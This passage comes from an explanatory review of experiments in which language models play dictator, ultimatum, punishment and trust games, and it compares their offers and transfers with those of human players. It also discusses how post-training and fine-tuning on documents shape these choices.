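The newest models in these dictator studies are also more generous than people. Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026), in *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), had GPT-5, Grok-4, YandexGPT 5 Pro, GigaChat 2 Max and Qwen3-235B divide $10 while playing male and female characters. Across 1,000 decisions, the "men" gave $3.57 on average and the "women" $4.18. In the 1998 Eckel and Grossman experiment on which the study was based, real men gave $0.82 and real women $1.60. Those human gifts are unusually low, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, but the models' averages are also well above Engel's 28%. The simulated women gave 17% more than the simulated men, a smaller gap than in the human experiment, where women gave nearly twice as much as men. Because the models were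 playing characters, these figures partly reflect how they depict people.

The same group, at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, ran dictator experiments that the Russian press reported in July 2026. According to Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), the models gave 41% to 68% more than people did. If people gave 28% of the money, the models gave about 39% to 47%. When the rules also allowed the dictator to take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, cautioned against calling this altruism in the human sense because he thinks models have no preferences or motives of their own and reproduce behavior found in their training texts.

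Models differ from people more clearly in the spread of their gifts than in the average gift. Human gifts tend to cluster at nothing and at half, as *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes, but many fall in between. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave exactly half in every run of the Turing tests described earlier, and Gemma 3 gave nothing in all of Cook and colleagues' basic versions of the game.

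Llama 4 Scout comes closer to the human distribution, with offers near zero and near half the pot. But about 90% of the variation in its offers is explained by its position in the game, the pot size and whether the prompt asks for a rationale. Scout gives much the same answer each time when the prompt stays the same, while human dictators who read identical instructions give different amounts.

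## How do language models make and answer ultimatum offers?

The gap between a player's ultimatum offer and dictator gift measures the effect of the responder's veto. If a player gives $2 as dictator and offers $4 as proposer, with the same sum to divide and the same wording, the veto accounts for the extra $2. Economists attribute this gap in people to fear of rejection. When applied to a language model, "fear of rejection" means only that the model offers more when the other player can say no.

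Whatever a player wants, their offer as proposer should not be smaller than their gift as dictator. If they give an amount as dictator because they like that division best, they can offer the same amount as proposer and get the same division if the responder accepts. A smaller offer would lead to a division the player likes less, and responders are usually more likely to refuse it. An offer equal to the gift is harder to interpret. People almost never refuse half, so a player who gives half as dictator may also offer half as proposer, even if they fully understand that the responder can refuse.

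### Offers with and without a veto

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) measured the gap in ten models. Its instructions and human data come from *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011), an experiment in villages in northeast India that tested whether people still reject unfair offers when refusing is very expensive. The pot ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. To get enough unfair offers, the experimenters told proposers that the lowest possible offer would earn them the most if the responder cared only about money. Proposers offered 19% on average, about half the usual 40%. The average fell from 24% at the lowest stake to 12% at the highest, and rejections almost disappeared as the stakes rose.

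Polachek and colleagues gave the models the same text, wrote a dictator version of it, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The prompts also told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. Each model gave 150 answers per condition, each a single number. The table shows the averages for the four stakes that people also faced. According to the paper's list of model identifiers, the model it calls Opus 4.1 was Claude Opus 4.5, and the one it calls GPT-5.1 was GPT-5.

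| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% |

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped doing so at 200,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not grasp the strategic difference between the games. GPT-4 gave 49% in the dictator game, where the recipient could not refuse, but offered only 23% in the ultimatum game, where the responder could. A player who expects lower offers to be rejected more often would not do this under any stable preference over the two players' payoffs.

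The instructions could also explain this result. The ultimatum version includes a long argument that a responder who wants money will accept anything above zero, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator version has a shorter passage about giving the minimum. A model that simply follows the advice in its prompt will therefore offer less in the ultimatum game, whether or not it can work out the consequences of a veto. Nobody has tested this dictator version on people, so it isn't known whether they would also offer less in the ultimatum game.

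The models were very sensitive to instructions. Every prompt began with an instruction to the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this instruction just before the request for a number. In the regression estimates, repeating it raised Kimi's offers by 30 percentage points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, but lowered Sonnet's by 7. Raising the stake a thousandfold lowered Kimi's offers by only about 5 points.

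People in the Indian experiment offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model to do this, and its offers started at 6%. Some other models' offers rose and then fell. Opus offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. Kimi offered exactly one rupee in all 300 replies at the two lowest stakes, an average of 19% at 2,000 rupees, and almost nothing above that. In the dictator game, Sonnet gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees every time, but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees every time. It offered 40% in the ultimatum game at that stake, so there it did offer more than it gave, although its averages show no such gap. Nothing about fairness or strategy makes 2,000 rupees special, so the models' choices probably depend on the numbers in the prompt in ways that have little to do with their value.

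Starting wealth made no significant difference to the Indian proposers' offers, but it did affect the models' offers. In nine of the ten models, 493 rupees of prior wealth reduced the offer, by about 15 points in GPT-4 and Kimi, 9 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 in the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered about 1 point more. A richer proposer can better afford to be generous, but can also better afford a rejection, which might justify a lower offer. It is hard to see why being able to afford a rejection would matter as much when the pot is 200,000 rupees as when it is 20.

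DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the self-interested benchmark. As dictator, it gave nothing in almost every reply. As proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In one published chain of thought, for a pot of 20 rupees, the model first reasoned that a rational responder would accept one rupee. It continued, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally." It then recalled that proposers usually offer 30% to 40% and that responders often reject offers below 20%, and settled on 5 rupees. Because R1 gives nothing when the responder cannot reject, that whole offer can be attributed to the risk of rejection. The model used results from published experiments to estimate this risk, which a later section examines. R1 may have given nothing as dictator partly because the instructions said that the smallest gift earns the dictator the most.

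### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used much plainer prompts, with no persona and no advice about what a proposer should do. They tested six models with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. In separate prompts, the models named the smallest share that they, or the person they were advising, should accept. They ran each setting at least 50 times. The table shows averages over all settings.

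| Model | Average offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini plays close to the self-interested benchmark as both proposer and responder. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offer well over half, which people almost never do. The averages are only a rough guide, because Araujo and Uhlig discarded more malformed answers in some settings than in others.

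The averages also combine settings in which some models made very different offers. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, but recommended about 20% when advising a person. Giving advice lowered the DeepSeek model's offers by 13 percentage points and GPT-5 mini's by 10, while Gemma's and Mistral's hardly changed. Several models in Cook and colleagues' dictator experiment also became less generous when they gave advice. In both experiments, models were most generous when the money they gave away belonged to nobody.

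Offers also depended on whether the other player was a person or an AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, whereas Gemma offered people 24 points less. Higher stakes usually made offers smaller. Each tenfold increase in the pot cut the offer by about 13 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It did not change GPT-5 mini's offers, and it raised Gemma's by about 6 points.

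The models had to write a rationale before naming their amounts, and they mostly justified offers above half as insurance against rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of ending up with something. When the models mentioned fairness, they usually presented it as a way to get the offer accepted. Many rationales also contained mistakes about game theory. Some called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Others recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, or described a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

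If the rationales are accurate, the model makes these offers to protect the proposer's payoff, so they are not evidence of prosocial motivation. But the offers make little sense for that purpose. People are already almost certain to accept an equal split, and Mistral's own minimum acceptable offer averaged 47%, so raising an offer from $5 to $9 costs the proposer $4 and barely reduces the risk of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. They suspect that the real cause is training for helpfulness and politeness, which a later section discusses.

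They also calculated how much money the proposers gave up, assuming that a person accepts 25% or more and that an AI responder has the same threshold as the model making the offer. When playing for itself, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 96% of the largest payoff it could have earned. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself against people, lost about 60%. A large loss can come from generosity or from offering too little. Llama gave nearly everything away, while many of GPT-5 mini's offers were so low that a typical person would have refused them under the assumed threshold.

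The calculation also showed that the DeepSeek model's advice was inconsistent with its own play. It advised people to offer an AI about 10%, but when it played an AI responder facing a human proposer, it demanded about 27% of a $10 pot and more than 10% at every stake. A person who followed its advice against the same model would therefore have had the offer rejected and earned nothing.

### Do small models misread the task?

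Offers of two thirds or more could come from models that don't understand the rules. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, the first large simulation of the ultimatum game, had five models answer every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 for 10,000 pairs of named players. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The largest model behaved much as people do, nearly always accepting half or more and rarely accepting $0 or $1. Its answers were also consistent, since a named responder who was more likely than others to accept $2 was also more likely to accept $3.

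Three of those smaller models nevertheless gave valid answers 94% to 99% of the time. Araujo and Uhlig kept an answer if the two amounts added up to the pot, so a model could give a valid answer by following the format and ignoring the veto entirely.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the experiment, shows other signs of confusion. According to the regression estimates, it advised a person playing against an AI to give away all of a $10 pot but only about half of a $100 pot. As a responder, it demanded at least half in most settings, yet accepted almost anything when both players were AIs. No obvious goal explains all of these choices.

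Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B is more than twenty times larger and offered even more when it played for itself against an AI. The answer format may be a source of error. The prompt gives the model "$10 to distribute" between the players, meaning the entire pot, but the answer template has one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute", meaning only the other player's share. A model that carried over the first meaning would enter 0 in the first field and 10 in the second, and its answer would look like extreme altruism. But the ambiguous word alone can't account for Llama 3.3 70B's behavior, because the model offered only 20% when it gave advice using the same template. Relabeling the field "amount for the other player" would be an easy test.

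Llama 3.2 3B seems at least as likely to have misread the game as to have acted on a social preference. Mistral 7B's rationales suggest that it recognized the risk of rejection but badly overestimated it. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 can clearly follow the rules, and they are among the least generous models. But understanding the game does not make every model selfish. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted their offers to account for the veto, yet as dictators they still gave 31% and 24%, respectively, after reading that they would earn more by giving less.

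### Punishing unfairness toward someone else

A responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment demanded much less than people do, and GPT-4o accepted $1 out of $100 in the Turing tests described earlier. (A later section covers responders who face a fixed schedule of offers.) But rejection is a poor measure of willingness to enforce fairness, because the responder is also the victim and may reject an offer out of resentment at being treated badly. Rejecting also costs the responder only the amount offered, so the most unfair offers cost the least to refuse.

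The third-party punishment game avoids both problems. In the version used in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), two players earn 30 points together and the first decides how to divide them. The second has to accept. An observer with 10 points sees the division and can pay to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Punishment leaves the second player's earnings unchanged. The observer gains nothing from it and has not been wronged. *Outraged AI* combined six divisions, from 15–15 to 20–10, with ten costs of punishment, from 0 to 9 points, to separate the effect of unfairness from that of cost.

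They compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played all 60 combinations 1,017 times, each time with a persona based on one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people and treated fairness as nearly all or nothing. Their punishment rate jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed roughly level as it became more unequal. They were also less sensitive to cost, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to people than the other two did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

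This pattern fits a rule such as "punish any unequal division" better than a weighing of fairness against money. The models had no money to lose, which makes their insensitivity to cost less surprising. People had very little to lose, since each point was worth 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost 0.09 yuan, about one US cent, but they still punished less as the cost rose.

Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate their emotions after seeing each division. More negative ratings went with more punishment, and both people and models punished less when the question was removed. This effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Liu and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions. Asking for the rating does change the choice, but the rating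 also becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once the model has written a strongly negative number, punishing is more consistent with that text, so the same result could occur even if the model had no emotional state before the question.

These results suggest that models tolerate unfairness toward themselves but punish unfairness toward others. This difference would be notable because people's rejection of low offers is often taken as a sign of a general concern for fairness. But the comparison mixes different models and prompts, and the personas in the punishment game included a score for sensitivity to injustice, which may have encouraged the models to punish. None of these studies gave the same model both games with the same wording.

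### When people face a model for real money

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had people play against ChatGPT for real money. An early version of ChatGPT, dated January 30, chose for another participant, who received the money. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games, including an ultimatum game with 10 units of experimental money that could be exchanged for pounds. Many made two choices in each role, one for a partner who decided personally and one for a partner whose decision ChatGPT made.

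People offered 4.81 units on average when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond for that person. The lower offers therefore still left a human participant with less money. As responders, people demanded at least 4.12 units from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is only 0.5% of the pot. Participants said in a questionnaire afterward that they cared less about equality when the AI decided for the other person.

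ChatGPT received this treatment even though it did not play selfishly. It offered more than people did and accepted lower offers, so fewer deals failed, and both proposers and responders could expect to earn more when it was involved. The prompt told it to pretend to be a person, so its choices are partly an imitation of human play. When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did toward people. Across the five games, participants who could let ChatGPT decide for them did so 38% of the time when the other player would know, and 41% when the other player would not.

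One possible reason for the colder treatment is that people hold a model to a different standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States. The British participants rated how socially appropriate it was for a dictator to give each amount from £0 to £10. For one group the dictator was a person, and for the other it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed.

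An equal split received the highest rating in both groups, so people seem to think that a model should give away half of its user's money, just as the user should. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B advised a person to offer only 20%, even though a proposer also risks rejection. Every gift from £0 to £7, including the equal split, still received a lower rating when the model made it than when the person did, so part of the objection is to delegating the decision at all. The difference was generally largest for gifts of £2 to £5, at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

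The American participants considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an ultimatum offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it, which suggests that they accept models as enforcers of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou also report that participants found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but this difference was significant only for offers of 6 to 10 units out of 10. Rejection normally serves as punishment when offers are low, and participants judged rejecting low offers about equally appropriate whether they came from a model or a person. A different norm for punishing unfair offers from models therefore can't easily explain why the people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment demanded slightly more from ChatGPT.

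## Do language models trust strangers and repay trust?

The chatbots tested in 2023 sent about half their money or more as trustors, much as people do. As trustees in a single round, they usually returned more than people did. A large transfer does not necessarily show trust, though, because GPT-4 sent almost as much when the other player could not repay it.

### Separating trust from generosity

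The amount a trustor sends does not alone show why they sent it. A trustor who sends $5 may expect to get more than $5 back. They may also want the trustee to have the money, since the trustee receives $3 for each dollar sent, or they may enjoy a gamble.

Expected profit can't fully explain why people send money, because at the average human return of 37%, a trustor gains only 11 cents on each dollar sent, and many trustors do worse. In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, trustors sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, 2006) notes that many later experiments also found an average loss.

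The economist James Cox separates the motives in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000) by comparing the trust game with a dictator game that has the same multiplier. In the dictator game, both players start with $10 and the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, but the second player can't return anything. Suppose someone sends $4 in this game, the amount they like best when nothing comes back. If they send $6 in the trust game and the trustee keeps everything, they end up with $4 and the trustee with $28, which they like less than the result of sending $4. They have therefore taken a risk by relying on the trustee, and Cox counts the extra $2 as trust.

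*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reports that in the version Cox published in 2004, trustors sent $5.97 on average and dictators sent $3.63. By this measure, about 61% of the money trustors sent reflects generosity and 39% trust. The players start with equal amounts, so any transfer puts the dictator behind, and a dislike of being ahead can't explain the generosity. Even so, 19 of the 30 dictators sent something, according to EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game*.

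The 39% is a rough estimate. In data Cox reported in 2000, trustors sent $6.00 and dictators $5.81, a difference too small to be evidence of trust. Later experiments mostly support the 2004 result. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design online with Americans and again found that people sent less when the other player couldn't return money. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) found the same with another online group. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan in which people played both games, sending $4.33 as trustors and about $1.35 as dictators. Their expectations of repayment predicted the difference.

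Brulhart (2023) reports a test with rich and poor trustees, because an altruistic trustor should send more to the poor ones. The results suggested that trust was the main motive and altruism at most a minor one. In contrast, most of the 297 British adults tested in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same amount whether or not the other player could return money.

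Cox applied the same logic to trustees with a third game, in which the second player received the money automatically and so had no trust to repay. Trustees in the ordinary trust game returned $4.94 on average, while players in this control gave $2.06. Neither Drucker and colleagues nor Mayo and colleagues could reproduce that difference, so trustees may be mostly sharing money as they ordinarily would, rather than repaying trust.

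Subtracting the dictator's gift removes the effect of generosity but not of attitudes to risk. Bohnet and Zeckhauser studied these attitudes with a simpler game, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe. Both players get $10 if the trustor refuses to take part. If the trustor takes part and the trustee cooperates, both get $15. If the trustee doesn't cooperate, the trustor gets $8 and the trustee gets $22. A trustor who cares only about average earnings should take part if the chance of cooperation is above 2/7, or about 29%. People demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when a lottery did, which economists call betrayal aversion.

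### GPT-4 with 53 personas

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, several older OpenAI models, and various sizes of the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna on most of these games. This is a different group from the Xie and colleagues who ran the Turing tests described earlier. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and every model played all 53.

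The six games were the trust game, Cox's tripled dictator game, the trustee and lottery versions of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of winning, and a trust game over several rounds. The 46% chance depended either on another player's cooperation or on a plain gamble. The table compares GPT-4's results with those of the earlier human experiments.

| Choice | People | GPT-4 |
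|---|---|---|
| Amount sent when the other player can return money | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Amount sent when the other player cannot | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Share who took a 46% chance that depended on a person | 54% | 72% |
| Share who took a 46% chance in a gamble | 29% | 21% |

GPT-4, like people, sent more when repayment was possible, and Xie and colleagues conclude from this that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. However, GPT-4's increase was only 60 cents, compared with $2.40 for people, and it just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. By Cox's measure, which counts this increase as trust, trust made up about 9% of GPT-4's transfer and 39% or 40% of people's.

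GPT-4's dictator gift of $6.30 was also more than a dislike of being ahead can explain. In the earlier example with a tripled gift, a dictator who disliked being ahead gave only $2.50, while one who valued both payoffs gave $7.50.

GPT-4 took a 46% chance far more often when the outcome depended on a person than when it was a gamble with the same odds. Xie and colleagues call this a prosocial preference. It could also come from the wording of the prompt, since text about trusting another player tends to continue differently from text about gambling.

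When Xie and colleagues raised the probability of cooperation in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models took part more often, as people do, and GPT-4 followed the human pattern most closely. Vicuna 13B showed no such trend and was also the exception in the 46% games. Vicuna 7B, one of the smallest models, sent more than any other, but the amount sent is a poor guide to trust in models like these. Llama 2 13B, for example, did not send more in the trust game than in the dictator game.

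Xie and colleagues also had each model write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum. One GPT-4 persona wrote of a "strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent $10. Another wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. Xie and colleagues reasonably take the match between text and amount as evidence that the transfers were not random. But the stated beliefs are part of the character the model is playing, and they include no estimate of how much money will come back. The personas also seem to have raised the amounts. GPT-4's median transfer was 70% with them, while a study without personas found that it sent about half.

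### One round and six rounds

That study, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, appeared in May 2025 but tested the versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard available between November 2023 and January 2024. Each player started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the trustee received triple that amount. The human data came from 82 women who had played the same games in an experiment on testosterone.

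In a single round, people and all three chatbots sent about half their points. As trustees, the chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of the points they had available, compared with 17% for people. Those points include the trustee's own 12, so if the trustor sends 8 points and the trustee receives 24, the trustee has 36 available. Returning 17% of that gives the trustor about 6 points, a loss of 2, while returning 32% gives about 11.5, a gain of 3.5.

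A trustor who will play six rounds with the same partner has a reason to build a relationship. In the first of these rounds, people sent more than in a single-round game, and the share they returned doubled to 34%. Claude also sent more, over 60%, but ChatGPT-4 and Bard still sent about half. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, well above the human level, while Claude and Bard returned 17% to 21%.

The chatbots also responded little to what their partner did. When a human trustee raised the share returned by 10 percentage points, the human trustor sent about 14 points more of their endowment in the next round. In the same situation, ChatGPT-4 sent 0.3 points more and Claude sent 2.3 points less. As trustees, people returned about 3 points more when the trustor sent 10 points more. Claude returned 1 point more, and the other two chatbots hardly changed. The chatbots' few reactions mostly weakened or changed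 direction when a die roll could end the game early. A trustee that returns much the same share however much the trustor sends seems to be sharing out of habit more than responding to trust.

Xie and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about GPT-4 in repeated play. They ran 16 pairs and looked for three patterns they had seen in people: trustees return more than the trustor sent, the return ratio stays stable, and the amounts rarely swing. GPT-4 showed each pattern in at least 87.5% of its pairs. But two players who ignored each other and repeated the same profitable exchange every round would also show all three patterns.

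A weakness of the 2025 study is that each chatbot played against itself, producing 30 single-round games, or five games of up to six rounds, in response to one request. Writing both players' moves together is closer to inventing a table of results than to reacting to a partner. A chatbot might adjust more if another player's choice arrived as a separate message.

Instructions changed the results more than the choice of chatbot did. When told to play selfishly, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% in a single round and Claude sent 20%, but Bard still sent 49%. A selfish trustor might send that much if it expected a good return, but selfish Bard returned only 17% as a trustee, so its trustors lost money on average.

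### What the models expect trustees to return

To tell whether a model sends money in the hope of profit, we need to know what it expects back. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured this expectation between November 2025 and January 2026 in 20 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.

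A single estimate shows little about how firmly a model holds it, so Yan and colleagues used a feedback loop. They told the model to imagine being a behavioral economist, showed it the results from five pairs of players, and asked what fraction of the money a new trustee would return. They used its answer to generate results for five new pairs, showed it those, and asked again, repeating this 30 times. They ran 30 such chains from each of nine starting return ratios between 0.1 and 0.9, or 270 per model.

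The method works because five results are too little evidence to override what the model already expects. Suppose that the model reasons like an ideal statistician whose prior expectation is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, with parameters α and β. Its best estimate after seeing the results is

estimate = (α + amount returned) / (α + β + amount received)

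The trustors in the five pairs always sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the trustees received $75 in total. For example, a model with α = 9.25 and β = 15.75 has an initial expected return ratio of 0.37, which carries the same weight as $25 of evidence. If the chain starts at a ratio of 0.9, the trustees return about $67.50, and the model's estimate is (9.25 + 67.50)/100, or about 0.77. The next results reflect a ratio of 0.77, and the estimate falls to about 0.67. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.37, so after ten steps the starting ratio has little effect and the estimate is within about 0.03 of 0.37, apart from random variation.

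This procedure recovers the average of the model's expectations, but it recovers their spread only if the model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. A model that always gave its best estimate would produce too narrow a distribution.

Yan and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the human return ratios in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, which have a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows when a model predicts return ratios that are rare in the human data. GPT-4.1 was closest to the human data, with a divergence of 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people give. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each had two peaks, as if for two kinds of trustee.

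The human standard deviation probably measures variation between the averages of experiments. Individual trustees vary far more. Among the 13 trustees in Cox's experiment who received $30, four returned nothing and three returned $20, according to EconPort. A model that matches the narrower distribution reproduces what a typical experiment finds, but not how much individual trustees differ.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own play as a trustee. The model saw one earlier exchange, received a transfer, and chose how much to return. They predicted its choice by combining that exchange with one of three prior expectations.

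| Prior expectation | Typical error | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
| All return ratios equally likely | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human data | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own, from the feedback loop | 0.119 | 0.823 |

GPT-4.1's own expectations predicted its returns best, but only slightly better than the human data did. Even the prior that treated all ratios as equally likely gave a correlation of 0.79, so the exchange that GPT-4.1 had just seen accounted for much of the success. The test covers only repayment by one model, so it doesn't show whether a model that expects a higher return sends more.

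GPT-4.1's expectations depended on who the trustor was. Yan and colleagues described trustors as high or low in warmth (good intentions) and competence. GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 18% to a trustor low in both, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. The trustor breaks even at 33%, so GPT-4.1 predicted that only warm trustors would profit. When the researchers named real people and professions instead, the two traits explained 81% of the variation in expected returns, although GPT-4.1 supplied the trait ratings itself.

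### Expected return or generosity?

The available evidence suggests that expected return explains only a small part of what models send. For example, GPT-4 gives money in the dictator game, where the recipient can't send any back. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Social Priors*, where they asked models how much they would send and how much they expected back.

Researchers trained copies of two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The documents said that most users want to help others for the "prosocial" copies, or to exploit others for the "antisocial" copies. Each copy then decided how much of $10 to send to another player. In a separate conversation, it estimated how much it would get back if it sent all $10.

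Antisocial OLMo predicted that a $10 transfer would return $13.20, but it sent an unfamiliar person only $1.10. Prosocial OLMo predicted a slightly lower return, $12.60, and sent $3.40. A player motivated only by money would have reason to send a lot at either predicted return. Caution could explain why both sent so little, but the predictions can't explain why Prosocial OLMo sent about three times as much.

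In Qwen, the amount sent sometimes rose with the amount expected back. With no information about the other player's past behavior, the prosocial copies expected more back than the antisocial ones and also sent more to people. But when the prompt included a record of ten exchanges in which an AI user had repaid generously, both kinds of copy expected about $15 back, yet the prosocial copies sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones $3.70.

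Kumar and colleagues also replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record of returns. Whatever the device did not return still went to the other player. After ten exchanges with poor returns, antisocial Qwen sent 8 cents when a person decided the return and $7.19 when the device did. The financial prospects and the benefit to the other player appeared the same in both cases, so neither expected profit nor simple generosity explains the difference. The pattern resembles betrayal aversion in people. Prosocial Qwen sent nothing to a person after three poor exchanges but $4.30 after ten, which is hard to explain by any stable motive.

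In the tripled dictator game, the prosocial copies of Qwen gave more to an AI user on average than the antisocial copies did, although the antisocial copies varied considerably between training runs. Reading about helpful users therefore seems to have changed how much the model gives as well as how much it expects back. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, discussed in a later section, tests whether altering a model's internal activity changes its decisions, including how much it transfers as a trustor.

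## Why are some models generous and others selfish?

GPT-4o gives half its money as dictator, while GPT-5 mini offers almost nothing as proposer. The two models differ in size, training data, post-training and how much they reason before answering, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing them. Experiments that change one of these things at a time give better evidence.

### From base model to assistant

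A base model has learned from text by many kinds of writers, some generous and some selfish. Post-training then makes highly rated answers more likely. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the result that standard methods aim for with a formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward is the answer's score, and β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose a base model matches Engel's human dictators, giving nothing 36% of the time, half 17% of the time and some other amount 47% of the time, and that reward/β is 0 for giving nothing, 3 for giving half and 1 for anything else. Training multiplies the three probabilities by 1, about 20 and about 2.7. Once they are rescaled to total 100%, the model gives half 68% of the time and nothing 7% of the time.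 These scores are invented, but they show how a preference among raters could turn a mix of answers into something close to GPT-4o's constant equal split.

Shapira and colleagues tested how well models predict people's choices, not how the models play. They compared base and assistant versions from the same developer on several games, including one in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. This game resembles the ultimatum game, except that a rejection usually leads to another offer. Across all rounds, the base version predicted people's decisions better in 75 of 79 comparisons. In the first round, which most resembles an ultimatum game, the assistant version did better in 61 of 93. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls models toward behavior that people approve of, which helps them predict one-off choices but not retaliation and other reactions to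 a partner's past moves.

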